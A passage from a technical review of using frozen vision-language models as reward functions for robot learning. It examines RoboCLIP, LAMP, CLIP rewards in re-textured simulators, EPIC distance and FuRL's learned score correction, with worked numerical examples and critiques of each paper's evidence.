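If the values are similarities, the test shows only that the model can tell which task a video belongs to. Suppose the sentence about closing the drawer scores 10 with a successful video, 11 with a failed one and 5 with a video of the button. The grid would look excellent, because both drawer videos score higher than the button video. But a robot trained on these scores would learn to fail, because the failed attempt scores higher than the successful one.

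Correlations would address that order, but ten videos per task give only a rough estimate. Ten pairs of unrelated numbers produce a correlation beyond ±0.63 about one time in twenty. If all the correlations in a row were low, even the description with the highest one could be a poor reward. A later paper co-authored by Sontakke, *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), found almost no correlation between RoboCLIP's text scores and progress on 17 Meta-World tasks.

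### What the robots learned from text

Sontakke and colleagues trained policies on three Meta-World tasks with the sentences "robot closing green drawer", "robot closing black box" and "robot pushing red button". The "black box" is a door, and the wording presumably describes how it looks in the simulator. That would make the wording a small, easy adjustment for appearance.

Sontakke and colleagues compared RoboCLIP with GAIL and AIRL, two methods that learn a reward by training a network to distinguish the robot's behaviour from a demonstrator's. Before any training on the simulator's true reward, the RoboCLIP policies earned more than twice as much of it as the GAIL and AIRL policies on all three tasks. GAIL and AIRL were fairly weak baselines here because they usually need many demonstrations, as the researchers acknowledge, and received only one. However, they had the exact positions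 of the robot and objects, while RoboCLIP's reward came from images.

In the paper, Sontakke and colleagues describe the robots as completing the tasks, but the videos on the project website show less consistent results. They note on the website that the door policy trained on text moves towards the door but fails to close it. A policy trained with a demonstration video does close it, and both kinds of policy succeed with the drawer.

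On harder tasks, such as turning on a faucet or pushing a coffee cup, training with a text description brought the arm to the right object but often no further. Then training the policy, not the VLM, on one demonstration with recorded actions raised the reward by about 200%. A VLM score too crude for learning a whole task may still greatly shorten the search for the object.

### A demonstration in place of a sentence

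For Franka Kitchen, Sontakke and colleagues recorded one demonstration for each of three tasks: moving the kettle, opening a sliding cabinet and opening a hinged cabinet. They left the model and the reward formula unchanged and used each demonstration's embedding as z^d.

Sontakke and colleagues measured success with a task reward that rises as the kettle or cabinet door gets closer to its goal, regardless of where the gripper is. GAIL and AIRL did poorly because their policies generally never touched the objects. They report that RoboCLIP's policies learned all three tasks without any other reward during training. Their charts show average rewards, not the percentage of successful attempts, so it is unclear how reliable these policies are.

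The policies also copied the style of movement in the demonstrations. In the sliding-cabinet video, the arm swept through a wide arc. The trained arm made a similar sweep, missed the cabinet at first, and adjusted to reach the handle. The hinged-cabinet demonstration included a twirl of the wrist. The trained policy reproduced the twirl but missed the handle, and opened the door by pushing near its hinge.

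When the reward is based on a sentence, the robot is free to find its own way of opening a door. A reward based on a demonstration also favours incidental habits of the person who recorded it, even when they conflict with a safer or quicker method.

A single demonstration worked better than two or four, although combining several might be expected to average out such habits. Sontakke and colleagues suspect that an average of embeddings need not correspond to any successful execution. Suppose two demonstrations have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), which average to (0.5, 0.5). An exact copy of either one scores 0.5 against the average. A video at (0.71, 0.71) scores 0.71, even if it shows the arm passing between two workable routes and hitting the door frame.

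The demonstration need not come from the robot's environment. For three Meta-World tasks, Sontakke and colleagues used animations of a hand pressing a button and opening a drawer, and a phone video of a person opening a fridge. The resulting policies earned two to three times as much true reward as GAIL and AIRL, but most of the benefit was in finding the object. The arm came close to the button but missed it, and grasped the drawer and the door without opening them fully. Sontakke and colleagues describe these rewards as "somewhat noisier." The videos looked different from the simulator and showed a hand or a person instead of a robot arm, so the experiment cannot show which difference mattered more.

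Researchers can also edit a demonstration with words. To train a robot to close a drawer, Sontakke and colleagues took the embedding of a video of a robot pushing a button, subtracted the embedding of "red button" and added that of "green drawer". The edited embedding produced a better policy than text alone. Editing demonstrations this way could reduce the number of recordings needed, but they tested it on only one task, and training became unstable when they later switched to the true reward.

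### Whether the Kitchen was misaligned

Sontakke and colleagues say RoboCLIP needs demonstrations in Franka Kitchen because the environment does not match S3D's training data. But the main text of their paper has no confusion matrix for the Kitchen and no result for a policy trained there with a text reward, so the mismatch is an assumption. Although it may well be correct, the experiments show only that a demonstration worked, not that a text reward would have failed.

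Later work with other models offers limited support. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) call Franka Kitchen visually more challenging than Meta-World, and they added a task explanation to their VLM's prompt to get more accurate answers there. But clutter can make a scene hard to interpret even if its style is familiar. In *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026), the robot-trained model RoboReward beat a sparse task reward on the Kitchen's microwave task but did worse than every method that gave a reward at each step. RoboReward grades a whole video from 1 to 5, so its infrequent feedback may explain the gap just as well as appearance does.

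### Motion or resemblance

Sontakke and colleagues propose that demonstrations work in the Kitchen because S3D's embeddings still represent motion there, even if they no longer represent meaning. The copied arc and twirl fit this explanation, but also a simpler one. The demonstration and the robot's attempts come from the same simulator, so an attempt that puts the arm in the same places produces similar pictures. Almost any network that gives similar embeddings to similar pictures would reward that attempt.

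A simplified calculation shows why a demonstration can help without any understanding of the task. Split each video embedding into a part s that all videos of the environment share and a part that varies between them. Call the varying part d for the demonstration and v for an attempt. The score is

(s + d) · (s + v) = s · s + d · s + s · v + d · v.

The first two terms are the same for every attempt, so they cannot affect the ranking. The last term is larger when the attempt more closely resembles the demonstration. The remaining term, s · v, could cause errors because it varies with the attempt but does not depend on the demonstration.

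The score for a sentence embedding t is t · s + t · v. Only t · v affects how the attempts rank, and it is useful only if the model connects the words with how progress looks in this simulator.

For example, let s = (10, 0, 0) and d = (0, 3, 0). A good attempt with v = (0, 3, 0) scores 109 against the demonstration, and a bad one with v = (0, 0, 3) scores 100. The good attempt scores 50.3 and the bad one 51.2 against a poorly aligned sentence with t = (5, 0.1, 0.4). Using the demonstration ranks the attempts correctly, even though the model aligns text with video no better than before. In this calculation, v could equally well represent the arm's position in each frame instead of its motion.

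Other research makes the simpler explanation more plausible. *TimeRewarder* (2025) describes Meta-World experiments with methods that match a robot's frames to those of a demonstration. By default, the robot and the demonstrator start from almost the same positions, so these methods can rely on superficial resemblance. They did poorly when the demonstrations had a much wider range of starting positions. RoboCLIP compares whole videos rather than individual frames, but it could benefit from the same resemblance when its one demonstration comes from the same simulator.

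A network that receives many frames does not necessarily represent the direction of motion. Xie and colleagues tested this with I3D, the network from which they derived S3D, by playing test videos backwards. On Kinetics, a collection of YouTube clips of human activities, I3D's accuracy was 71.1% in both directions. On a collection with categories such as pushing something from left to right, accuracy fell from 45.8% to 15.2% when the videos were reversed. The network had learned to use the order of frames only where the categories required it. HowTo100M's narrations name both objects ("sander") and actions ("sanding down"), so how strongly S3D represents motion after training on them has to be tested.

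Sontakke and colleagues tried an S3D network with random weights, because untrained networks can still respond usefully to images. It did worse than the pretrained network with one demonstration. This is good evidence that pretraining helped, but it does not show that pretraining helped by teaching the network about motion, since it also improves how a network represents objects and their positions.

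The RoboCLIP paper also replaced S3D with CLIP, which scored only the last image of each episode against a text description. The resulting policy did very poorly, and the paper infers that CLIP lacks information about motion. But the comparison also changed the training data, the number of frames and the type of task description. Giving CLIP the last frame of the demonstration instead of text would have been a fairer test. The rewards in the chart are positive, unlike those for the Kitchen tasks, so these comparisons probably used Meta-World and provide little evidence about a mismatch in the Kitchen.

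A more direct test would score the same recorded attempts against altered versions of the demonstration. Playing it backwards, or repeating its last frame 32 times, would remove the correct motion but keep much of the appearance. Re-rendering it with new textures would change the appearance but keep the motion. If motion explains the result, the ranking of attempts should stay similar with new textures and change substantially when the correct motion is removed.

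A later result limits how much either explanation can account for. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (Huey, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested RoboCLIP on ten Meta-World tasks, using one demonstration per task with altered timing, such as a long pause before the robot picks up a tool. RoboCLIP failed on all ten. It also did badly on several of the tasks when the timing was normal, so the altered timing doesn't fully explain the failures. The information S3D extracted from a single demonstration was often not enough to teach the task.

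### Help from the simulator

In RoboCLIP's experiments, only the reward came from images. The policy received the true state of the simulation, including the exact positions of objects, which a real workshop would not provide. This was meant to isolate the effect of an image-based reward, but it meant that the robot itself did not have to see the drawer. A policy that works from camera images would have to learn to interpret an unfamiliar scene while learning the task.

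Second, Sontakke and colleagues trained for a fixed number of steps and then kept the version of the policy with the highest true reward. They list this as a limitation, because outside a simulator a person would have to watch the robot and choose. The selection also favours a flawed reward, because if a policy improves and then learns to exploit errors in the score, picking its best version hides the decline. Even without exploitation, the best of ten equally good versions is expected to score about 1.5 standard deviations above their average by luck, if their measured rewards vary independently.

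The main result is still useful, because one recording per task replaced both a hand-written reward and the training of a large model. But the developer has to make a new recording for each task, which is much less convenient than describing the task in words.

### LAMP and the noise within an episode

In *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*, Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023) kept language descriptions of the task but used the score only for pretraining. In RLBench, another robot-arm simulator, they first plotted the scores that three frozen models gave to expert executions of several tasks. All three models' scores were highly noisy and did not rise smoothly, so they concluded that training a policy directly on these scores was unlikely to give stable results.

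The three models calculate their scores differently:

- R3M learned from first-person videos of people. It compares the current image with the first one and estimates how well the instruction explains the change.
- InternVideo takes eight frames spread over the episode so far and compares their embedding with the instruction, much as RoboCLIP does.
- ZeST uses CLIP. It multiplies the change in the image embedding since the start by the difference between the instruction and its opposite, such as "open microwave" and "close microwave".

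ZeST's subtraction removes any part of the image embedding that stays the same throughout the episode, including any constant effect of the simulator's style. Its curve was still noisy, which suggests that a constant shift was not the main problem. The plots cannot show how much of the remaining noise came from appearance, because Adeniji and colleagues did not score the same executions in a more realistic scene. Noise within an episode also does less harm to a method like RoboCLIP, which uses only the final score, as long as good episodes still end with higher scores than bad ones.

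Their method, LAMP, uses the R3M score only while the robot is exploring, before it has a particular task to learn. The reward in this phase is

r = 0.9 × novelty + 0.1 × R3M score.

The novelty term, from the Plan2Explore method, is high when several learned predictions of what will happen next disagree. The R3M score steers this exploration towards objects mentioned in the instruction, which changes from episode to episode. Afterwards, the robot learns its task from a hand-written reward based on the simulator's state. Errors in the VLM score can waste exploration time, but the score no longer determines what counts as success.

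Adeniji and colleagues also covered the simulator's table, walls and floor with textures cut from Ego4D, the collection of first-person videos R3M was trained on, and varied the textures between episodes. This is an easy way to make a scene look more like a model's training data. Their further tests varied the instructions, the model and the weighting of the reward, but not the textures, so the benefit of this step is unknown.

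On the RLBench tasks, robots that had explored with LAMP consistently learned faster than robots starting from scratch, and at least as fast as robots that had explored for novelty alone. The VLM can account only for the gain over novelty alone, which varied by task.

Adeniji and colleagues tested whether the meaning of the instructions mattered by replacing them with lines from Shakespeare and then training the robot to pick up a cup. Exploration guided by Shakespeare prepared the robot about as well as relevant instructions did without the novelty term, but much less well with it. Without the term, the robot may have benefited simply from pursuing many different rewards, whatever they meant. Improved learning is therefore weak evidence that a VLM has interpreted a scene correctly, unless the experiment also includes irrelevant instructions for comparison.

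## CLIP rewards in simulators with changed textures

Adeniji and colleagues gave their simulator more familiar textures but did not measure the effect. Rocamonde and colleagues measured this effect for their CLIP cosine reward. They changed how the simulator rendered the scene, without changing the model's weights, and then compared CLIP models of different sizes.

### A mountain with and without textures

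The first tests used two classic control problems. In CartPole, a cart moves from side to side to keep a pole balanced. In MountainCar, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth in a valley until it is fast enough to reach a flag on the hill. Rocamonde and colleagues removed the rules that end an episode early, because these rules reveal information about the task. If the episode ended when the pole fell, any reward that was always positive would teach the agent to keep the pole up, even if CLIP's scores were meaningless.

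In CartPole, the CLIP reward plotted against the pole's angle was highest when the pole was upright. In MountainCar's standard plain rendering, the reward plotted against the car's position was highest in roughly the right place, but the rest of the curve gave poor guidance on how to get there. Textures were then added to the car and the hill to make the picture look more like a car on a mountain. With these textures and a correction called goal-baseline regularization, the reward rose towards the flag in much the same shape as the hill.

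With most strengths of the correction, agents trained on the CLIP reward succeeded in 100% of attempts in CartPole and in the textured MountainCar. No training run produced a successful agent in the plain MountainCar.

Rocamonde and colleagues conclude that CLIP rewards are meaningful only where the scene is photorealistic enough for the image network to interpret. CartPole fits this conclusion badly, because the reward worked there even though its standard picture, a black box and a brown bar on a white background, is no more realistic than the plain MountainCar. It may matter more whether the picture recognisably shows what the sentence mentions, since an upright bar looks upright in any style but a plain curve may not look like a mountain.

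### Goal-baseline regularization

The correction needs two sentences. One describes the goal, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", and the other describes the scene without the goal, such as "a humanoid robot". Let g and b be the embeddings of the goal and baseline sentences and s the embedding of the image, all scaled to length 1. Let L be the straight line through b and g. The reward is

R(s) = 1 − ½ ‖α proj_L(s) + (1 − α)s − g‖²,

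where proj_L(s) is the point on L closest to s, and α is a number from 0 to 1 that sets the strength of the correction. With α = 0, the formula gives the ordinary cosine reward. With α = 1, only the image's position along the line from baseline to goal counts, and everything at right angles to that line disappears.

For example, let g = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and b = (0.8, −0.6, 0), so the goal and baseline differ only in the second number. An image close to the goal has the embedding (0.6, 0.48, 0.64), where the large third number comes from a shadow unrelated to the task. An image further from the goal has the embedding (0.96, 0.28, 0). Their cosine rewards are 0.77 and 0.94, so the image further from the goal scores higher. With α = 1, the rewards are 0.993 and 0.949, so the closer image scores higher, as it should.

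The correction can't remove effects of appearance that lie along the line. It can also discard useful information if the difference between the two sentences doesn't capture everything that matters. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore tune α, and report that most intermediate values did better than 0 or 1.

The correction takes almost no effort, since it only requires writing a second sentence, but its benefit was limited. It did not fix the reward in the plain MountainCar. For a simulated humanoid learning to kneel, it brought the scores closer to human labels, especially with smaller CLIP models. For three poses that the humanoid had not fully learned without the correction, a strength of 0.2 made little difference, and strengths of 0.4 and 0.6 made the results worse.

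### The kneeling humanoid

The main texture test used a humanoid in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with the largest CLIP model and no regularization. Rocamonde and colleagues recoloured the robot's body and the background to look more realistic. The original camera moved with the robot and made some poses impossible to judge, so they also replaced it with a fixed one that pointed slightly downwards.

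| Textures | Camera | Success at kneeling |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 36% |
| Realistic | Original | 91% |
| Realistic | Fixed | 100% |

On their project page, Rocamonde and colleagues call the texture change the most important. The comparison cannot fully establish this because it leaves out the original textures with the fixed camera. That combination might also have reached 90%, which would mean that either change alone was nearly enough. After the texture change, the camera change could add at most nine points.

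For the paper's main results, the researchers trained with four random seeds per task and kept the version of the policy with the highest CLIP reward. One of them then watched 100 attempts of 100 steps each and estimated how much of each attempt the robot spent in the right pose. An attempt counted as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of the steps. Kneeling meant having both knees on the floor without losing balance. The paper gives no separate number of seeds for the texture comparison.

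Choosing the policy by its CLIP reward is a stricter test than the one for RoboCLIP, where Sontakke and colleagues chose by the true reward. A developer without a true reward could also choose by CLIP reward, and doing so would tend to select any policy that had learned to exploit errors in that reward.

However, the 100 attempts all come from one policy. They measure that policy well, with a standard error of about five percentage points for the 36% figure, but they don't show how often training would produce a similar one. If only 30% of training runs produced a policy that kneels, picking the best of four runs would still yield one about 76% of the time. Some of the gap between 36% and 91% could therefore be luck, though probably not all of it. The rater could presumably also tell from the videos which textures were in use. Rocamonde and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation was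 basic and possibly biased, and they published videos so that readers could judge the results.

In the scene with realistic colours, the humanoid learned five of eight poses with 100% success, including the splits and the lotus position. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of attempts and never succeeded at crossing its arms or standing on one leg. Standing on one leg may be physically impossible because the simulated feet are round. Even with these colours, CLIP was not sensitive enough to small differences in arm position.

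### EPIC distance and the size of the model

Rating videos by hand is slow, so Rocamonde and colleagues also used EPIC distance, which compares two reward functions without training a policy. The method first adjusts each reward to remove certain differences that cannot change which policy is best, such as a constant offset. It then calculates the ordinary (Pearson) correlation ρ between the adjusted rewards over a set of states:

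D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

A distance of 0 means that the two rewards agree perfectly, about 0.71 that they are unrelated, and 1 that they are exact opposites.

For kneeling, the true reward is 1 when the robot kneels and 0 when it does not. The correlation then simplifies to

ρ = (σ_true / σ_CLIP) × (average score of kneeling images − average score of other images),

where σ is the standard deviation of each reward. The distance thus shrinks when CLIP separates the two groups of images more clearly relative to the overall spread of its scores. In the earlier numerical example, if half the images show success, the EPIC distance is about 0.29 in the familiar scene and 0.65 in the unfamiliar one.

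Rocamonde and colleagues compared four CLIP models on the kneeling task, from smallest to largest: RN50, ViT-L-14, ViT-H-14 and ViT-bigG-14. EPIC distance to the human labels fell steadily, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of model size. But the success rate was 0% with each of the three smaller models and 100% with ViT-bigG-14.

A steady improvement can produce such a jump because the learner searches for the pose with the highest score. Suppose the best wrong pose always scores 0.270, while kneeling scores 0.262, 0.266, 0.269 and 0.272 with the four models. The increases are similar in size, but only the last one makes kneeling the most rewarding pose.

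The images may also have hidden some errors, because they came from policies trained with the largest model and may include few of the poses that the smaller models wrongly preferred. Lindner, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *VLM-RM*, a summary of the same project, mention that smaller models led to behaviour that looked like reward hacking, which disappeared with larger models. A developer using EPIC distance to choose a model should therefore include images from policies trained with each candidate.

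The scale test used only two seeds per model. If a smaller model led to kneeling in 30% of training runs, there would still be a 49% chance that both runs failed. The zeros therefore show that the smaller models were unreliable, but don't rule out that they could sometimes work. Lindner and colleagues say they tested scale only on kneeling because human evaluation is expensive.

Both model size and the scene's appearance affected the results. The larger model, ViT-bigG-14, reached 36% even with the original textures and camera, while the smaller ViT-H-14 reached 0% in what appears to have been the improved scene. However, a larger model needs more computation for every image it scores.

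### Familiar scenes or visible bodies

Rocamonde and colleagues conjecture that realistic scenes work better because they are closer to CLIP's training data. This agrees with evidence that CLIP classifies drawings and flat renderings poorly when its training data contains few of them. But recolouring a body and its background also changes how clearly the limbs stand out. If the original thigh and floor had similar shades, CLIP might also have failed to detect the bent knee in a photograph with those shades. The camera result fits the visibility explanation better, because a fixed view from slightly above shows the pose more clearly without making the materials more realistic.

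To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could vary realism and contrast independently while keeping the camera fixed:

| | Limbs stand out | Limbs blend in |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic materials | Both explanations predict a good reward | Only familiarity predicts a good reward |
| Flat, artificial colours | Only visibility predicts a good reward | Both explanations predict a poor reward |

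The experimenter could check that the two "stand out" versions are equally clear by asking people to name the pose in each rendering under a time limit. They would then score the same recorded poses in all four versions and train policies with several seeds in each. If visibility is the cause, a contrasting colour and a well-placed camera would be enough, and both are available in a real workshop. The developer would need realistic rendering or a different model if the cause is familiarity.

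### Evidence from later models

Some recent observations suggest that pretrained models work better on images that look familiar. *VoLo* (2026), a system that directs robots through long tasks, uses pretrained tools to find objects in images. These tools worked on realistic images from the Isaac Sim simulator but often failed on MuJoCo renderings. One frequently returned no box, or a box with the wrong label, for everyday objects such as mugs and plates. Another, when asked to point at an object in a flat-shaded scene, pointed to the centre of the image. The same failures occurred in several MuJoCo-based collections of scenes, so the paper attributes them to the renderer. But flat shading also hides edges and depth, so the objects may have been hard to see regardless of familiarity.

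In *BioVLN* (2026), visibility probably mattered more. GPT-4o correctly named laboratory equipment in only 4 of 30 rendered views, although it knew all six kinds from text. It called a waste bin with only one or two distinct surface colours a "gray square". Correcting the lighting and brightness raised the number of correct answers from 0 to 2 out of 3 views for an incubator, and from 0 to 2 out of 6 for a centrifuge. *BioVLN* proposes that recognition nearly disappears below about 5,000 distinct colours. But the incubator already had more than 6,000 when GPT-4o failed to name it, so the number of colours cannot fully explain the failures.

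*ENACT* (2025) comes closest to the missing control. It takes images of household activities from a simulator and asks a model to put either shuffled images or shuffled actions into the right order. The same frames appeared in four versions:

- the simulator's usual ray-traced rendering
- a higher-quality rendering that simulates the paths of light more fully
- a cheaper rendering without reflections and several other lighting effects
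- a photographic version redrawn by the image generator GPT-image-1

Neither GPT-5 mini nor the open model InternVL3.5-241B did significantly better or worse with any version. But much wider fields of view, which make objects look smaller, significantly lowered GPT-5 mini's accuracy. Raising the camera by half a metre lowered the model's accuracy at ordering images by 13 percentage points.

These results suggest, but do not establish, that newer models need less realism than CLIP did. Even the simplest rendering in *ENACT* was ray-traced, so it was probably more realistic than the original MuJoCo humanoid. Each combination of question type and length had only 50 questions, so the test could have missed a difference of several percentage points. It also treated the versions as unrelated samples, although they shared the same questions. A paired comparison would have been more sensitive. Finally,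 putting a few distinct events in order requires less precision than rewarding small movements.

Success judges show a similar pattern. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing gives 0.50. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.76 on real videos and 0.77 on simulated ones. The real and simulated tasks were different, so the similar scores do not prove that appearance had no effect. Even on real footage, judgments could be unreliable, and no model exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks filmed with real robots, where success often depends on small details of contact.

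Navasardyan and colleagues then cropped the images without changing their style. Given four frames and the instruction, Gemini drew a rectangle around the area needed to judge the outcome, and the judge received only that area. With Gemini as the judge, average balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. It rose from 0.693 to 0.800 on SimplerEnv, a set of simulated scenes in which the important object is small, but fell from 0.857 to 0.837 on the other simulated source, which includes Meta-World.

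The large gain on SimplerEnv depended on the judge, because the same rectangles did not help the open model Gemma-4-31B there. Averaged over all sources, however, cropping raised Gemma's accuracy from 0.768 to 0.787, and blacking out everything outside the rectangle instead raised it to 0.784. Blacking out leaves the object at its original size, so most of the benefit seems to come from removing distractions rather than enlarging the object.

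Cropping is easy to try before fine-tuning because it needs no robot data or training, although it adds a call to a second model and can remove useful context. Its results on the two simulated sources show that developers need to test it in their own scene.

### Realistic images before scoring

Another option is to keep the simulator as it is and translate its images into photographs before the reward model scores them. *ENACT* did this for ordering questions and found no measurable gain. Image generators often misdraw grippers and misinterpret what a robot is doing, so *ENACT* needed detailed rules telling the generator to preserve every shape and pose. If the generator drew a gripper closed around an object it had missed, the reward model would score the failed grasp as a success, even though it had read the translated image correctly.

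Translation can also go the other way, from real images to simulated ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model* (2026) describes XIPER, a reward model that first trains a network to convert real camera images into the simulator's style, using randomly collected data from both the simulator and the real robot. A video prediction network then learns only from expert videos in the simulator, so untranslated images of the real robot would be unfamiliar to it. The translation also removes irrelevant details, such as cables, before scoring. In recorded episodes of a real robot, the scores carried useful information about the true task reward. The researchers did not train a robot on these scores, so it is unknown whether a policy would learn to exploit the translator's mistakes.

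Some researchers replace the renderer with a video world model, a network that generates the frames that follow a robot's actions. *World-Gymnast* (2026) trains policies inside such a model, and GPT-4o gives each generated video a reward of 0 or 1. The prompt includes a warning that the video may contain artifacts. *WorldGym* (2025) uses the same kind of judge and reports high accuracy, but *RLVR-World* (2025) found VLM verdicts on generated videos unreliable in early attempts and used human raters instead. A world model changes the simulated physics as well as the appearance, so these results cannot isolate the effect of visual realism.

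There is better evidence on using realistic images to train policies. *RoboRender* (2026) turns simulator videos into photorealistic ones and trains robot policies on them. On real robots, policies trained on plain simulator images succeeded in 48% of attempts, those trained on images with randomly varied appearance in 70%, and those trained on RoboRender's images in 80%. Random variation, the simpler method, produced about two-thirds of the gain. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) also found that higher rendering quality consistently improved success on real robots.

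These gains may not carry over to a frozen reward model. The policies were trained on the new images and then had to act in a real scene, so more realistic images made training more like the test. A frozen reward model doesn't learn from the simulator, so the new images help only if they make its scores rank behaviour more accurately. A developer can check this by scoring the same recorded successes and failures before and after changing the images.

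In simulation, the judge can use more than images. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) gives Gemini 2.5 Pro the video frames and the simulator's record of where the robot and objects are. This record can supply details the frames don't show, such as whether a drawer has moved, but a real workshop would need extra sensors to provide them.

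## Correcting the score while the large model stays frozen

A developer can also leave both the scene and the large model unchanged and correct the model's score. Fu and colleagues do this with their method, FuRL. They call a frozen model's score "fuzzy" because it roughly captures what a task is about but gets details wrong. FuRL trains two small networks on top of the frozen embeddings, using the robot's successes and failures as labels.

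### The raw LIV score on Meta-World

Most of the experiments use LIV, a CLIP-like model intended for robot control. Both arms described earlier learned from LIV scores. One stayed near a window without touching its handle, and the other got stuck in a corner instead of opening a door.

A comparison over 50 trajectories helps explain this behaviour. The scores of an expert overlapped heavily with those of a partly trained policy that never succeeded. Some of the failing policy's states scored at least as high as the expert's finished task, so an arm that reached such a state would gain little reward by leaving it.

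During training, Fu and colleagues add the score to the sparse task reward:

r = r_task + 0.05 × r_VLM

The VLM score matters even at a weight of 0.05, because until the first success the task reward is the same at every step and only the VLM score favours one action over another. Across ten Meta-World tasks, the standard learning algorithm SAC had an average success rate of 37% with the task reward alone and 28% with the raw LIV score added. With the score added, success rose from 60% to 80% when the arm only had to reach a position, but fell from 50% to zero on the door-opening task.

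### Two small networks and a ranking loss

FuRL's two networks have two layers each. One transforms the text embedding and the other the image embedding, and the new VLM reward is the cosine between the results. Training compares two frames at a time. If o⁺ should score higher than o⁻, the loss is

ℓ = max(0, r(o⁻) − r(o⁺) + 0.1).

It falls to zero once the better frame leads by at least 0.1.

Suppose the instruction has the embedding (1, 0), a frame from a failed attempt (0.8, 0.6) and a frame from a successful one (0.6, 0.8). The failed frame has a cosine score of 0.8 and the successful frame only 0.6, so the loss is 0.8 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.3. If an image network learned to swap the two numbers in each frame's embedding, the successful frame would lead by 0.2 and the loss would be zero.

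If the frozen model had given both frames the embedding (0.8, 0.6), this correction would be impossible. A network gives equal outputs for equal inputs, so the scores would stay equal and the loss would stay at 0.1. A detail that is barely present in the embedding is also hard to recover, because a network that amplifies it may also amplify the effect of a passing shadow. The networks help most when the embedding records the detail clearly but its cosine with the instruction gives that detail too little weight.

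FuRL uses two kinds of frame pairs. The first matches a frame from a successful attempt with one from a failed attempt and always treats the successful attempt's frame as better. This is a rough guide to progress, because it ranks the opening frame of a success, with the arm far from the drawer, above a frame from a failure in which the gripper is already on the handle. The second takes two frames ten steps apart in the same successful attempt and treats the later one as better. These pairs counteract that error by ranking frames near the handle above opening frames.

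### Finding the first success

Both kinds of pairs require at least one success, and an arm stuck in a corner never succeeds. Fu and colleagues therefore train a second SAC agent on the task reward alone. In each episode, the two agents take turns controlling the arm, switching every 50, 100, 150 or 200 steps, and both learn from the combined data. The second agent gets no reward for staying in states that the VLM overrates, so it can move the arm away from them. The alternation stops once the agents have collected 2,500 frames from successful attempts.

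An optional goal image can help before the robot first succeeds. FuRL ranks frames from failed attempts by how close their frozen embeddings are to the goal image's embedding. This compares images with each other, so it avoids any mismatch between the text and the simulator's appearance, but it still depends on the frozen image features.

The table shows average success rates over the ten tasks. The goal stays in one place throughout a training run in the first column and moves between attempts in the second.

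| Training method | Fixed goal | Moving goal |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 37.0% | 49.8% |
| Raw LIV score added | 28.0% | – |
| Second agent added | 54.0% | 57.4% |
| Trained networks added | 70.0% | – |
| Goal image added (full FuRL) | 76.0% | 64.6% |

With a fixed goal, the largest gain, 26 points, came from the second agent, which does not correct the score. The trained networks added 16 points, and the goal image added six. There were five runs per task, so the goal image's gain equals three more successful runs out of 50. With moving goals, the networks and goal image together added only about seven points, and the averages varied by five to seven points between runs.

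With random, untrained networks, the success rate was 24%, so adding layers without training them was not enough. With CLIP instead of LIV, the success rate was 38% for the raw score and 70% for the full method, so LIV's focus on robots gave it no visible advantage in this simulator. A version without the pretrained embeddings did better than the task reward alone but worse than FuRL, which suggests that the labels and the second agent account for part of the improvement.

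No method learned to insert a peg or to pick up an object and place it elsewhere. On the pushing task, FuRL's success rate fell from 80% with a fixed goal to 6% with moving goals. Its policy shoved the cylinder instead of grasping it. The arm also sometimes hid the cylinder or the goal from the camera, and a network that works from the image embedding cannot recover what the image doesn't show.

### Where the labels come from

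The correction needs success labels from the robot's own environment, and Fu and colleagues trained the networks separately for each task. A simulator can supply the labels automatically. Fu and colleagues did not test the method in a workshop, where a person or a sensor would have to judge each attempt. Those judgments already form a sparse task reward, so FuRL speeds up learning from such a reward but does not replace it.

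FuRL's networks would learn to correct any consistent error, including one caused by a vague instruction, so the method's success doesn't confirm Fu and colleagues' belief that domain shift caused the inaccurate scores.

Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, try to improve the score without success labels. They freeze the original weights and add LoRA adapters, which are small trainable matrices, inside the image network. The adapters have 180,000 weights, or 0.2% of the model's total. Unlike FuRL's networks, the adapters act before the model finishes computing the embedding, so they might preserve details the model would otherwise discard.

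One version of the method uses pairs of images that should receive the same score, such as a pole leaning 15° to the left and 15° to the right. It minimises

½ × (spread of scores for equivalent images) − ½ × (spread of scores for different images),

where the spread is the standard deviation. This loss does not specify which of two different images should score higher. If an image scores 0.27, a different image has the same effect on the loss at 0.15 as at 0.39, since the spread is 0.06 either way. The correct order has to come from the model's existing knowledge. A second version makes the score change in proportion to the simulator's state, which a workshop would have to measure.

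Koussios and colleagues tested the method on two control problems and two robot tasks. EPIC distance to the true reward fell in all four, from 0.43 to 0.28 for CartPole but only from 0.34 to 0.31 for reaching with a robot arm. However, they had first trained each model on the true reward until it could partly solve the task, so the method improved scores that were already roughly right. These experiments don't show whether it can correct the scores of a model that badly misinterprets an unfamiliar scene.

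Small heads can also work with generative models. *World-Env* (2025) adds one to LLaVA, a frozen generative VLM. LLaVA receives 32 video frames and a question about whether the robot has completed the task, and the head converts LLaVA's internal embedding into a probability of success. Training pushes this probability towards 1 for successes and 0 for failures. FuRL's ranking loss doesn't train the score towards fixed values, and its corrected score stayed below 1 even at the goal. Such a score is enough to guide exploration, but a developer who wants to end an episode on success needs a reliable threshold.

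### A head on features that keep positions

CLIP and LIV summarise a whole picture in one embedding, which may contain little information about a small gap between a gripper and a handle. *Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) uses frozen features that preserve more of the layout. Its image network, DINOv3, has 21 million weights and produces a separate list of features for each small patch of the picture. The head receives compressed features for every patch from two cameras, one of them on the gripper. DINOv3 does not process text, so a separate frozen language model encodes the instruction.

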